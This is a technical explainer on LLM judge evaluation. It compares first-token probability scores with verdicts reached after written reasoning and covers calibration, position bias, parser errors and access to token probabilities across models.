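# When a judge model's snap score and its reasoned verdict disagree

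## Two ways to read a verdict from a judge model

A judge model is a large language model that evaluates text, usually from another language model. It may score one response, choose the better of two, or mark an answer as correct or incorrect. Developers use judges because human ratings are slow and expensive, and because open-ended questions have no answer key for a simple program to check against. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared several such judges with people. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

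Whoever runs a judge model can read its verdict before or after it writes out its reasoning. Suppose a judge compares responses A and B. Before writing anything, it assigns probability 0.70 to the letter A as its verdict and 0.30 to B. These probabilities give the snap score. It then writes a paragraph weighing the two responses and concludes that B is better. This conclusion is the reasoned verdict. The two disagree, and whoever runs the judge can record only one of them.

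Reversals like this do occur. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested four open models with no more than about 8 billion parameters. For each model, they took 300 pairs on which it opened with a verdict and checked whether the text that followed ended on the same verdict. Qwen3-4B ended on the other one in 15 of the 271 pairs with a readable conclusion (5.5%), Phi-3.5-mini in 14 of 257 (5.4%), Qwen3-8B in 8 of 285 (2.8%) and Llama-3.1-8B in none of 300. The prompt asked for exactly one character, so any reasoning went against the instruction, and the researchers expect more divergence with prompts that invite reasoning. They left out the leading commercial judges because their interfaces do not expose the numbers needed to compute a snap score.

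### From tokens to a snap score

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

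Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit for A is 0.85 higher than the logit for B, then A is exp(0.85) ≈ 2.34 times as probable as B. If A and B are the only possible tokens, their probabilities are about 0.70 and 0.30.

There are always other tokens in play, though. A judge might put 0.56 on A, 0.24 on B and the remaining 0.20 on words such as "Both" or "Looking". The usual practice is to keep the verdict tokens and rescale them to add up to one, so A gets 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, write the same rule for a judge that answers YES or NO. They add up the probability of every token that expresses YES, and divide by the total for YES and NO together:

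p(YES) = P(YES tokens) / [P(YES tokens) + P(NO tokens)]

Rescaling throws away information. A judge that assigns a probability of 0.007 to A and 0.003 to B also gets a snap score of 0.70, although its first token would almost never be a verdict.

The printed letter carries less information than the probability behind it. If the software takes the most likely token, a judge that gives A a probability of 0.51 prints the same letter as one that gives it 0.99. Gulati and Wunder describe the bare YES or NO as a one-bit version of the underlying score. A snap score shows which answer the judge favors and by how much, and that margin is much of the reason people use it.

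### Most likely score and weighted mean

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses together and picks one. In pointwise scoring, it rates a single response on a scale, such as 1 to 5. Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise comparison scales poorly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while pointwise scoring can miss small differences between two good answers.

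With two letters and one order of presentation, reading the snap score is simple, because the more likely letter is also the one above 0.50. A rating scale allows two summaries. One is the most likely score, which statisticians call the mode. The other is the mean, in which each score counts in proportion to its probability. Take three responses rated from 1 to 5:

| Response | Probability of each score | Most likely score | Weighted mean |
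|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 on 3, 0.40 on 4, 0.10 on 5 | 3 | 3.60 |
| Y | 0.30 on 2, 0.60 on 3, 0.10 on 4 | 3 | 2.80 |
| Z | 0.45 on 1, 0.55 on 4 | 4 | 2.65 |

X and Y tie on the most likely score, though the judge's probabilities clearly favour X. Z has a higher most likely score than Y but a lower weighted mean. An evaluator who compares a weighted mean from before the reasoning with a single digit written after it can therefore find a disagreement that the reasoning did not cause.

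Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean score with the most likely score on GPT-4o and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. In pointwise scoring, most of its advantage came from ties. On a nine-point scale without written reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs in RewardBench, a set of responses with known preferences, and the mean favored the better response in 72% of those ties. Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35% of the pairs, and the mean was right in 69% of them. Where the most likely scores did not tie, the two methods were about equally accurate. So the mean mostly recovers slight preferences that the most likely score misses, and there is less reason to expect it to correct a clear but wrong preference.

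The same choice arises in pairwise comparison when the evaluator shows each pair in both orders to guard against a judge that favours the first response. Suppose the judge gives response A a probability of 0.90 in one order and 0.40 in the other. Counting the judge's choices gives a tie, with one vote for each response, while averaging the probabilities gives A 0.65. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods using Llama-3.1-8B, which reasoned in writing before choosing either response or a tie. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they took the most likely option in each order and then combined the results, and 73.1% when they averaged the two distributions before taking the most likely option.

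### Three numbers that people confuse

The judge in the earlier example gave A a probability of 0.70 before reasoning, then argued for B. When its reasoning ends, the next token will be the verdict letter. An evaluator who reads the probabilities again at this point might find a post-reasoning probability of 0.98 for B. The judge may also have written that it is 80% confident, which is its stated confidence. The evaluator then has three figures for the proposition that B is better: 0.30 before reasoning, 0.98 after reasoning, and 0.80 as stated by the judge.

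The first two come from the same kind of computation but depend on different text. In symbols, where x is the prompt with its two responses and r is the rationale (the reasoning text that the judge writes before its verdict):

snap score for B = P(B | x)

post-reasoning probability for B = P(B | x, r)

The second figure depends on every word of the rationale. If the model has already written there that B is better, a high probability for the letter B mainly shows that the model will finish its text consistently. Wang and colleagues found narrower score distributions after reasoning for both judges whose spread they reported.

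*Cherry-pick Override* (June 2026) used this number to test whether one of a judge's four possible verdicts, CONFLICTING, had been a serious candidate when the judge chose another. The test read the probabilities at the token that began the verdict in the judge's structured output. But a reasoning field came before the verdict field, so the judge had already committed to a verdict in prose. The paper concludes that the verdict token "transcribes that commitment rather than deciding it". A near-zero probability for CONFLICTING at that token was therefore not evidence that it had never been a serious candidate.

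Mathematically, the snap score for a verdict need not match how often the judge reaches that verdict after reasoning. Suppose an evaluator runs the judge 100 times, sampling a new rationale each time, and 65 runs end in B. The 65% estimates the probability that the judge chooses B after writing a rationale. The 0.30 is B's share of the verdict probability when the judge gives its verdict immediately. The two figures describe different events, often under different prompts.

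A judge model produces a stated confidence such as "80%" in the same way as any other text, and no formula connects it to the probability of the verdict token. Stated confidence is useful in practice because an evaluator can ask any model for it, including models whose providers hide the logits. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can have trustworthy token probabilities and untrustworthy stated confidence, or the reverse. They ask researchers to say which signal they tested. Without that information, a reader cannot tell what a figure labelled "judge confidence" measures. Villuri and colleagues make a similar request about verdicts.

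### Where the two practices came from

Probability-weighted scoring became common through G-Eval, a method for rating machine-written summaries and dialogue. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, had noticed that one digit, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, often dominated the ratings. Models also tended to return whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts of different quality tied. Their remedy was the weighted mean:

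score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

In G-Eval's illustration, a summary of a football story gets 2.59 for coherence. G-Eval uses an unusual chain of thought in which the model writes general evaluation steps from the criteria, then fills in a form with scores only. The model writes nothing about the particular summary before rating it, so the result is what this report calls a snap score.

The weighting helped GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4. On a benchmark of news summaries, it raised the average Spearman rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. On Kendall's rank correlation, GPT-4 did better without the weighting, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how that measure handles ties. Because GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, Liu and colleagues sampled 20 answers per item and used the frequencies instead. These are coarse estimates.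 If the true probability is 0.70, an estimate from 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.10.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still uses this method. GPT-4o rates responses from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherency, and each final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If GPT-4o gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 30 and 0.4 to a score of 40, the final score is 34.

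*AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to comparisons. It ranks models by how often a judge prefers their outputs to those of a fixed baseline model. Version 2.0, from January 2024, changed the prompt so that the judge outputs a single token, and replaced the yes-or-no preference with one computed from token probabilities. The single token made judging cheaper and faster, and the two changes together reduced the judge's bias towards long responses, which the developers had not expected. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate as the average probability of preferring the evaluated model across 805 instructions. With three instructions and probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the win rate would be 60%, while counting wins would give 67%.

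Reason-first judging comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions introduced by Zheng and colleagues. They prompted the judge to give a short explanation first, then a verdict in a fixed format that software can find. They valued the explanations partly because a person can read them to see the judge's stated criteria.

A judge model told to explain first may still give its verdict first. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the correct total cost of some books is $280, but one response gives $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 began by calling the second response correct, then added $100, $90 and $90 and got $295. It had reached $280 when given the question alone, so Zheng and colleagues tried a stronger prompt that told the judge to solve the problem itself before comparing the responses. They tested ten mathematics questions, each with the responses in both orders. GPT-4 accepted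 a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments under the default prompt and in 6 of 20 under the stronger one. Supplying a reference answer that GPT-4 had generated separately reduced the failures to 3. Twenty judgments is a small sample, but the default prompt already asked for an explanation, so the improvement seems to come from working out the answer rather than just writing more.

### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

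To judge which signal is better, an evaluator needs cases with known answers and a definition of "better". One measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known answers. The known answer to a mathematics problem can come from a checked solution, but for matters of taste it comes from people, who sometimes disagree. Wang and colleagues computed accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons where the human raters were unanimous.

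Calibration concerns the confidence attached to each verdict. A judge is well calibrated if its verdicts at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. The common summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

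ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of verdicts in bin m and N is the total.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Two hypothetical judges show how much these measures can differ. Each gives five verdicts, the first three right and the last two wrong.

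| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the three right verdicts | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |
| Confidence in the two wrong verdicts | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| ECE | 0.37 | 0 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Judge 1 ranks its verdicts perfectly, because in all six pairings of a right verdict with a wrong one, the right verdict has the higher confidence. But its average confidence is 0.97 and it is right 60% of the time, so with all five verdicts in one bin its ECE is 0.37. Judge 2 has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes.

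Which judge is more useful depends on the job. Judge 1 is better for a team that can recheck two verdicts in five, because its two lowest scores are its two errors. Gulati and Wunder point out that choosing a fixed number of low-scoring cases for review depends only on their order, so it does not require calibration. But Judge 1's scores would badly mislead a team that reads 0.97 as "wrong three times in a hundred". Judge 2 shows why a low ECE is weak evidence by itself. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model can push ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy every time. They also discuss the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. It is about 0.37 for Judge 1 and 0.24 for Judge 2. The Brier score penalises Judge 1's overconfidence, but Judge 2's lower score does not mean it is better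 at locating errors.

Papers use AUROC for two different rankings. Some rank answers by p(YES), as Gulati and Wunder do, and others rank verdicts by confidence, as in the example of the two invented judges above. When a judge says whether an answer is correct, p(YES) = 0.05 is a low score for the answer but implies 95% confidence in the verdict NO.

### What a gain in accuracy says about the conflicts

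Studies often report how many points reasoning added to a judge's accuracy. That figure does not show how often the reasoned verdict is right when it contradicts the snap score, but you can work this out with a short calculation if there are only two possible verdicts and no ties.

Let d be the disagreement rate, the share of cases on which the two signals choose different answers. Let q be reasoning's win share, the share of those disagreements in which the reasoned verdict is correct. On the remaining 1 − d of cases the signals agree, so they are right together or wrong together. Call their shared accuracy there a. In a disagreement with only two options, exactly one signal is right, so the snap score wins the share 1 − q. This gives

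accuracy(reasoned) = (1 − d)a + dq

accuracy(snap) = (1 − d)a + d(1 − q)

and, after subtraction,

accuracy(reasoned) − accuracy(snap) = d(2q − 1).

The shared accuracy a drops out. Only the conflicts can make one signal more accurate than the other.

Suppose the snap score and the reasoned verdict disagree on 20% of cases, and the reasoned verdict is 4 points more accurate overall. If q is the share of disagreements in which the reasoned verdict is right, then 0.04 = 0.20 × (2q − 1), so q = 0.60. In 1,000 cases, the two disagree on 200. The reasoned verdict is right in 120 of these and the snap score in 80, and the difference of 40 is the 4-point gain. Although the reasoned verdict is more accurate on average, it is wrong in 40% of the disagreements.

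The same 4 points can describe very different judges:

| Disagreement rate d | Win share q behind a 4-point gain |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.55 |

At the top of the table, reasoning rarely changes the answer and is right every time it does. At the bottom, it changes the answer in two cases out of five and is right in barely more than half of them. If the accuracy difference is zero and there are any conflicts, q is exactly 0.50. The difference can never exceed d. For Qwen3-4B in the experiment by Villuri and colleagues, the opening token and the conclusion differed on 5.5% of the readable pairs, so switching from one to the other could raise or lower accuracy on the readable pairs by at most 5.5 percentage points.

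The formula doesn't hold when both verdicts can be wrong. On a scale of 1 to 5, for example, a snap score of 4 and a reasoned score of 2 are both wrong if the right score is 3. Both verdicts can also be wrong under MT-Bench's pairwise prompt, which allows a tie as a third verdict. In such cases the evaluator has to count separately the share of disagreements that reasoning gets right, q, and the share that the snap score gets right, s. The difference in accuracy is then d(q − s), where q and s may add up to less than one.

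The win share is also an average over all conflicts. If q were 0.60 for the judge in the opening example and we knew nothing else about the case, B would have a 60% chance of being the right choice. But we also know that the snap score gave A 0.70, rather than 0.51 or 0.99. To tell whether that score should change the choice, we need labelled conflicts that show how often snap scores near 0.70 are right when the reasoned verdict disagrees.

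## Checking that the disagreement is real

An evaluator has to count conflicts to measure reasoning's win share, but some apparent conflicts come only from how the software reads the snap score. The usual method looks only at A and B, so it returns a verdict even when the judge was about to write "Let me compare the two responses" instead. Villuri and colleagues call this a forced read.

Two common kinds of tool make forced reads. Some evaluation programs score only the permitted answers and ignore anything else the judge might write. Constrained decoding blocks every token except the permitted ones, so the judge has to begin with a verdict. Developers like this because the software always finds a verdict in the reply. The alternative is to let the judge write freely and then search its text for a decision.

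### How often the first token is a verdict

Villuri and colleagues compared forced reads with written verdicts from five open models: Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The response pairs came from JudgeBench (620 pairs on technical questions) and LLMBar (419 pairs on following short instructions). Each judge saw each pair in both orders, under the same one-character prompt as in the reversal test. For the forced read, the researchers took the verdict whose token had the larger logit at the first position. For the written verdict, they let the judge write up to 500 tokens and searched the text for a stated decision. If they found none, they tried once more with a limit of 1,500. They switched off Qwen3's built-in thinking mode, so it cannot explain the results.

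They counted a pair as compliant if the judge's most likely first token, out of its whole vocabulary, was a verdict token in both orders. The compliance rate varied widely over the eight conditions they list in detail, out of ten:

| Judge | Benchmark | Verdict tokens | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LLMBar | X/Y | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.998 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.971 |
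| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.885 |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 1/2 | 0.676 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.663 |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | A/B | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.506 |

An evaluator can't rely on a compliance rate from someone else's study, because the rate can change with the labels, the comparisons and the prompt. On JudgeBench, replacing only the labels X and Y with 1 and 2 raised Qwen3-8B's compliance by 17 points. Keeping X and Y but switching to LLMBar's simpler comparisons raised it from 0.506 to 1.000. Model size didn't predict compliance either, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 complied more often than both the smaller and the larger one. Villuri and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Llama-3.1-8B, almost perfectly compliant here, opened with a valid answer only 9.5% of the time under a multiple-choice prompt.

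### What a forced read returns

Even if the judge was not about to give a verdict, the forced read could pick up a faint preference for the better response. Villuri and colleagues tested this by swapping the order of the two responses in 924 non-compliant pairs. The forced verdict flipped to the other response on 829 pairs (89.7%), while the verdict in the judge's text flipped on 439 (47.5%).

With two verdict tokens and no ties, a verdict flips exactly when the judge picks the same slot in both orders. In 827 of the 829 flips, that slot was the first, so on most of these pairs the forced read reflected only which response came first, not which was better. The verdicts in the text were also unreliable. They flipped on 47.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from a judge choosing at random in each order.

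A check of overall accuracy would probably miss the problem. The two methods' accuracy differed by less than one point in seven of the ten conditions, and by 6.7 points at most. A judge that always picks the first slot is right in one of the two orders, so it averages 50% on those pairs, and the written verdicts were also near chance on them. Villuri and colleagues conclude that forced reads mislead people who audit a judge for position bias far more than people who only use its verdicts.

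Comparing snap scores with reasoned verdicts can produce false conflicts when the snap score is a forced read, which extracts a verdict even if the judge opens with something else. Suppose a judge evaluates 1,000 pairs in one order. On 600 it opens with a verdict, and in 24 of those its text ends by favoring the other response. On the remaining 400 it opens with something else, and the forced read picks the first response every time. If the text favors the second response in half of those 400, the evaluator counts another 200 conflicts, for a total of 224, although the judge opened with a verdict in only 24 of them.

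The false conflicts also distort the win share, q. Suppose the reasoned verdict is right in 18 of the 24 real conflicts and 100 of the 200 false ones. The evaluator would calculate q = 118 / 224 ≈ 0.53 and conclude that reasoning hardly matters when the signals disagree, even though q is 0.75 on the real conflicts. With a stronger judge, the error could go the other way. If its text is usually right on pairs where it doesn't open with a verdict, the false conflicts will make reasoning look better at settling disagreements than it is.

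All 924 pairs came from the Qwen3 models. Phi-3.5-mini had only 18 non-compliant pairs and Llama-3.1-8B had one, so the preference for the first slot may not hold for other model families.

Real conflicts can occur even when compliance is high. The reversals described earlier, on 0 to 5.5% of pairs, all followed an opening verdict. Typically, the judge began with the verdict X and then wrote that Response Y followed the instruction better. Phi-3.5-mini complied on 97.1% of JudgeBench pairs, yet had the second-highest reversal rate. Compliance and reversal rate were uncorrelated across the four judges in that test, though four judges are too few to establish much.

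### Checks on the snap score

The evaluator measures the compliance rate first because it takes only one pass of the model over each prompt, with no labels or generated text. The evaluator records the most likely first token for every case and sets aside the cases where that token isn't a verdict, since they may have no opening verdict for the reasoning to contradict.

Next, the evaluator makes sure that the snap score counts every token for each verdict, as Gulati and Wunder's rule requires. A model's vocabulary usually contains several versions of a letter, such as "A" with and without a space before it. Suppose a judge gives these probabilities:

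| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "A" | 0.30 |
| "A" after a space | 0.10 |
| "B" | 0.35 |
| "B" after a space | 0.01 |

Counting only the bare letters puts B ahead, 0.35 to 0.30, but counting all four tokens puts A ahead, 0.40 to 0.36. If the reasoned verdict is A, only the first calculation shows a conflict. Hosted models may return only a short list of the most likely tokens, and any version of a letter missing from that list then counts as zero.

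The same sums also give the total probability of the verdict tokens, which is 0.76 in this example. This total can be low even when the judge is compliant, because compliance depends only on the top token. For example, a judge that gives A 0.30, B 0.05 and spreads the rest over dozens of ways to begin a sentence is compliant, but its verdict tokens total only 0.35. There is no established minimum, but a practical test is to sort the cases by this total and compare the disagreement rate at the top and the bottom. If most conflicts occur where the total is low, the reading method is the likely cause.

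Then the evaluator swaps the two responses and reads the snap score again. In the opening example, the judge gave response A 0.70 when it came first. If the judge again gives 0.70 to the first slot after the swap, response A gets 0.30, and its average over the two orders is 0.50. The averaged snap score then favors neither response, so it no longer conflicts with the reasoned verdict. If response A gets 0.66 after the swap, its average is 0.68 and the conflict stands. The reasoned verdict needs the same test, because a verdict that changes with the order is weak evidence against a stable snap score.

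Low compliance sometimes has a harmless explanation. The judge may write a line break, a formatting mark or the word "Answer" before its letter, which puts the verdict a token or two later. The evaluator can then read the probabilities at the position where the model writes its letter. Weng and Huang (2026) did this in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*. They found the position from each model's own short answers, and the two letters together held at least 87% of the probability there. The evaluator can also use prefilling, which means supplying the beginning of the reply, such as "The better response is", and reading the next token. Villuri and colleagues consider prefilling a plausible remedy but did not test it. It could still push an undecided judge towards the first slot, so the order swap remains necessary.

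The snap score must be read at a token position before any reasoning. This is easy to get wrong when the judge replies in JSON, a structured format with named fields. A JSON object opens with a brace, so the first token is never a verdict, and the verdict field often follows an analysis field, as it did in *Cherry-pick Override*. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) used judges that analysed the evidence before answering yes or no. With JSON output, GPT-4.1-mini gave its answer token a probability above 0.999 on at least 99.4% of samples in three public benchmarks. An evaluator who mistook this post-reasoning probability for a snap score would find almost no conflicts, however often the reasoning had changed the verdict.

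### Checks on the reasoned verdict

The parser, the software that extracts the verdict from the judge's text, can also create false conflicts. A judge names both responses many times while comparing them, so a parser that takes the first letter it finds will often be wrong. Villuri and colleagues searched for explicit decisions such as "the answer is X" and ignored bare mentions. Weng and Huang took the last choice the model expressed and had a language model check the outputs that their rule flagged as doubtful.

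Even a small error rate matters, because real conflicts may be rare. Suppose the judge truly contradicts its snap score on 5% of cases, and the parser reports the wrong response on 4% of cases, independently of the conflicts. The measured disagreement rate is

0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.086.

Parser errors, the second term (0.038), make up 44% of the apparent conflicts but only 4% of all cases. Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen outputs would expect to find about two errors and might decide that the parser is good enough. The same person would expect about 22 in 50 apparent conflicts, so reading the conflicts is a much more efficient way to find parser errors.

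Some texts contain no verdict to extract, because the judge calls a tie or reaches the token limit before it concludes. Villuri and colleagues reran the unfinished cases with a limit of 1,500 tokens, which resolved 95% of them for Qwen3-8B but only 54% for Qwen3-1.7B. They excluded the 88 replies that still had no verdict. An evaluator should report such cases separately, since counting them as verdicts for either response would add conflicts that the judge never expressed.

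Finally, the evaluator reruns the reasoning several times with random sampling. Suppose the judge picks response B in 55% of runs and its snap score also favors B. A single run will contradict the snap score 45% of the time, even though both favor B overall. Several runs would reveal this split. If the software instead always picks the most likely token, it will normally reproduce the same text, so rerunning it doesn't show how firm the conclusion is.

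### Generating text only where it is needed

Full reasoning on every case takes a lot of compute, so Villuri and colleagues propose a shortcut. The software accepts the judge's first token if it is a verdict. Otherwise, it lets the judge write and takes the verdict from the text. In their ten conditions, the judge had to write on only 1,678 of 11,596 prompts, counting each order separately, which is 85.5% less generation than writing every time. The reduction ranged from 58.9% in the condition where the judge opened with a verdict least often to 100% where it always did.

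For Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench with X and Y, forced reads flipped with the response order on 73.1% of pairs, and the shortcut reduced this to 51.1%. The shortcut also introduces errors because it ignores the text that would have followed an opening verdict. Villuri and colleagues estimated the error rate from the reversals they measured, at 0 to 5.5% of compliant pairs depending on the judge. If a judge opens with a verdict on 8,550 of 10,000 prompts, then at a 5.5% error rate about 470 of those verdicts would differ from what the judge would have concluded.

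These are also the real conflicts, so the shortcut is no use for finding them. It suits evaluators who have already measured the reversal rate on a sample with full text and found it acceptably low. The sample needs to be fairly large, because even though Llama-3.1-8B had no reversals in 300 pairs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was still 1.3%.

### Which models expose token probabilities

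Checking compliance and the total probability on the verdict tokens requires access to token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them in full, but they are less consistently available for hosted models. Qi and colleagues reported that, as of March 2026, Anthropic provided none for any version of Claude, and OpenAI provided none for its reasoning models when reasoning was switched on.

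OpenAI has kept this restriction in its newer models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in late November 2026, developers must remove the settings that request token log probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. According to the September entry for Astra in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Astra doesn't support log probabilities at all.

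An evaluator who uses GPT-6 Sol as a judge can try to get a snap score with reasoning off and a reasoned verdict with it on, but the change of setting may itself cause the two to disagree. It is cleaner to keep reasoning off for both and, for the verdict, ask the model to write its rationale in the visible reply.

Qi and colleagues wrote that GPT-5.4-mini exposes log probabilities when reasoning effort is "none". In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, however, a developer posted a request of this kind that worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4-mini. It is therefore worth sending a test request before designing an evaluation around these numbers.

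OpenAI's Decisions API also returns a probability without the tokens behind it. The API uses GPT-6 Luna to answer questions with a fixed set of answers. OpenAI announced its general release on October 22, 2026, in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*. For a yes-or-no question, it returns an estimated probability that the condition is true (*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, asked whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals and got a probability of 0.0. His printed output doesn't list the tokens, so a user can't tell from it whether the model would have opened with a verdict or how much probability the verdict tokens held. The order swap still works because it needs only the final probability for each order.

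## What reasoning does to the verdict's probability

Suppose a conflict remains after these checks. The judge gives response A a snap score of 0.70, writes its rationale, and then gives B a post-reasoning probability of 0.99. The 0.99 mostly repeats the rationale's conclusion and reveals little about how strongly the judge favors B overall, so the fact that it is larger than 0.70 is not in itself a reason to follow B.

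### A sum over rationales

A judge that reasons first could write many different rationales about the same two responses. Its overall probability of reaching a verdict v is a sum over all of them:

P(v | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(v | x, r)

Here P(r | x) is the probability that the judge writes rationale r, and the last term is the post-reasoning probability. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses the same formula to describe chain-of-thought reasoning in general.

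Take a judge with ten equally likely rationales for a pair. Seven end in favor of A and three in favor of B, and after each one the judge gives 0.99 to the letter it has just argued for. Then

P(A | x) = 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696.

The judge picks A with a probability of about 0.70, but an evaluator who reads the probabilities after a single rationale will see 0.99 for A seven times in ten and 0.99 for B three times in ten.

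A single rationale gives some evidence of which way the judge leans. Suppose the evaluator thinks the judge is equally likely to be one that reaches A in 70% of its rationales or one that reaches B in 70% of them. A rationale that ends in B is 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as likely if the judge leans towards B, so after seeing one, the evaluator should assign a 70% probability to that lean. Using the 0.99 as that probability would give odds of 99 to 1 instead of about 2.3 to 1.

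These probabilities describe what the judge tends to conclude, and B might still be the better response. The reasoning may have uncovered something that was not available at the first token. The evidence for that would be how often the reasoned verdict is right on labelled examples where it disagrees with the snap score. A verdict probability of 0.99 isn't enough to show it, because a careless rationale can produce that number as easily as a careful one.

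The snap score need not match the judge's overall probability after reasoning. Even with the same prompt, it would be the value of P(v | x, r) for an empty rationale, which is only one term of the sum. The two figures of 0.70 for A in these examples match by coincidence. On an arithmetic question, a judge might give the wrong answer a snap score of 0.70 and then reach the right one in 95 of 100 rationales. The sum would then give the right answer a probability of about 0.94, and the evaluator would have good reason to think that the judge's reasoning consistently opposes its snap score. The evaluator would need repeated runs to see this, because any one of the 95 would show only that the right answer had a probability of 0.99 after that rationale.

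### One written verdict is one draw

Many evaluators set the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so the software picks the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding). This gives one rationale per case, but its verdict need not be the one the judge reaches most often. For example, a judge might open with "Response B" with a probability of 0.4 and then always favor B, while its three other possible openings, each with a probability of 0.2, always lead to A. Greedy decoding would return B, although A has a total probability of 0.6.

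Hosted models can give different verdicts on the same input even at a temperature of zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four commercial judges ten times on identical inputs. One test was Arena-Hard, in which the judge compares a model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts there had a flip rate of 4.9% between runs. On the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, the rate was about 40%, which implies that its verdict changed at least once on roughly one comparison in eight. Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate was only 0.13%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 5% to 10%. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause but suspects small numerical differences in how cloud servers process requests in batches. Such differences could greatly affect a judge that reasons, because one changed word early in a rationale can alter everything after it.

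With random sampling, verdicts can vary more. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 closely matched pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against a pair's majority verdict. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge, eight of the 29 pairs exceeded 20%. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses between runs, so some of these flips come from a preference for one position.

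In that dataset, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average. For the judge with a 70% preference for A, a single run would return A 70% of the time, a majority vote of five runs 84%, and a majority vote of 11 runs 92%.

*Cherry-pick Override*, by Haoran Xu, directly compares a verdict's probability after reasoning with its repeatability. Xu ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the same fact-checking claims through two hosting services, with the same prompt and greedy decoding. The verdicts differed on 62 of 279 claims, or 22%. On the service that exposed token probabilities, the judge's chosen verdict never had a probability below 0.99998, so a probability near 1 did not mean that the other service would return the same verdict. The two services may have run the model with different software or numerical precision, so the 22% can't be attributed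 solely to variation between rationales.

### Narrower scores and the weighted mean

Wang and colleagues found that score distributions narrowed after reasoning, and the effect was large for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o rated responses one at a time, the spread of its score distribution was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

This narrowing doesn't show that GPT-4o had become more certain overall. The variance of a judge's scores has two parts, the average variance within each rationale and the variance between rationales:

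Var(score) = E[Var(score | r)] + Var(E[score | r])

Suppose half of a judge's rationales end in a near-certain 3 and the other half in a near-certain 4. The standard deviation of the score is almost zero after any one rationale, but 0.5 across all of them. Wang and colleagues read the distribution after one greedily decoded rationale per case, so they could observe only the spread that remains after a single rationale. They acknowledge that they did not average over many rationales.

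The narrowing still matters to anyone using the weighted mean, whose main advantage is that it picks up slight preferences. If a rationale ends by awarding a 4 and the judge then puts a probability of 0.99 on 4, the mean is almost exactly 4. Any preference that still shows in the mean's decimals depends on the wording of that one rationale.
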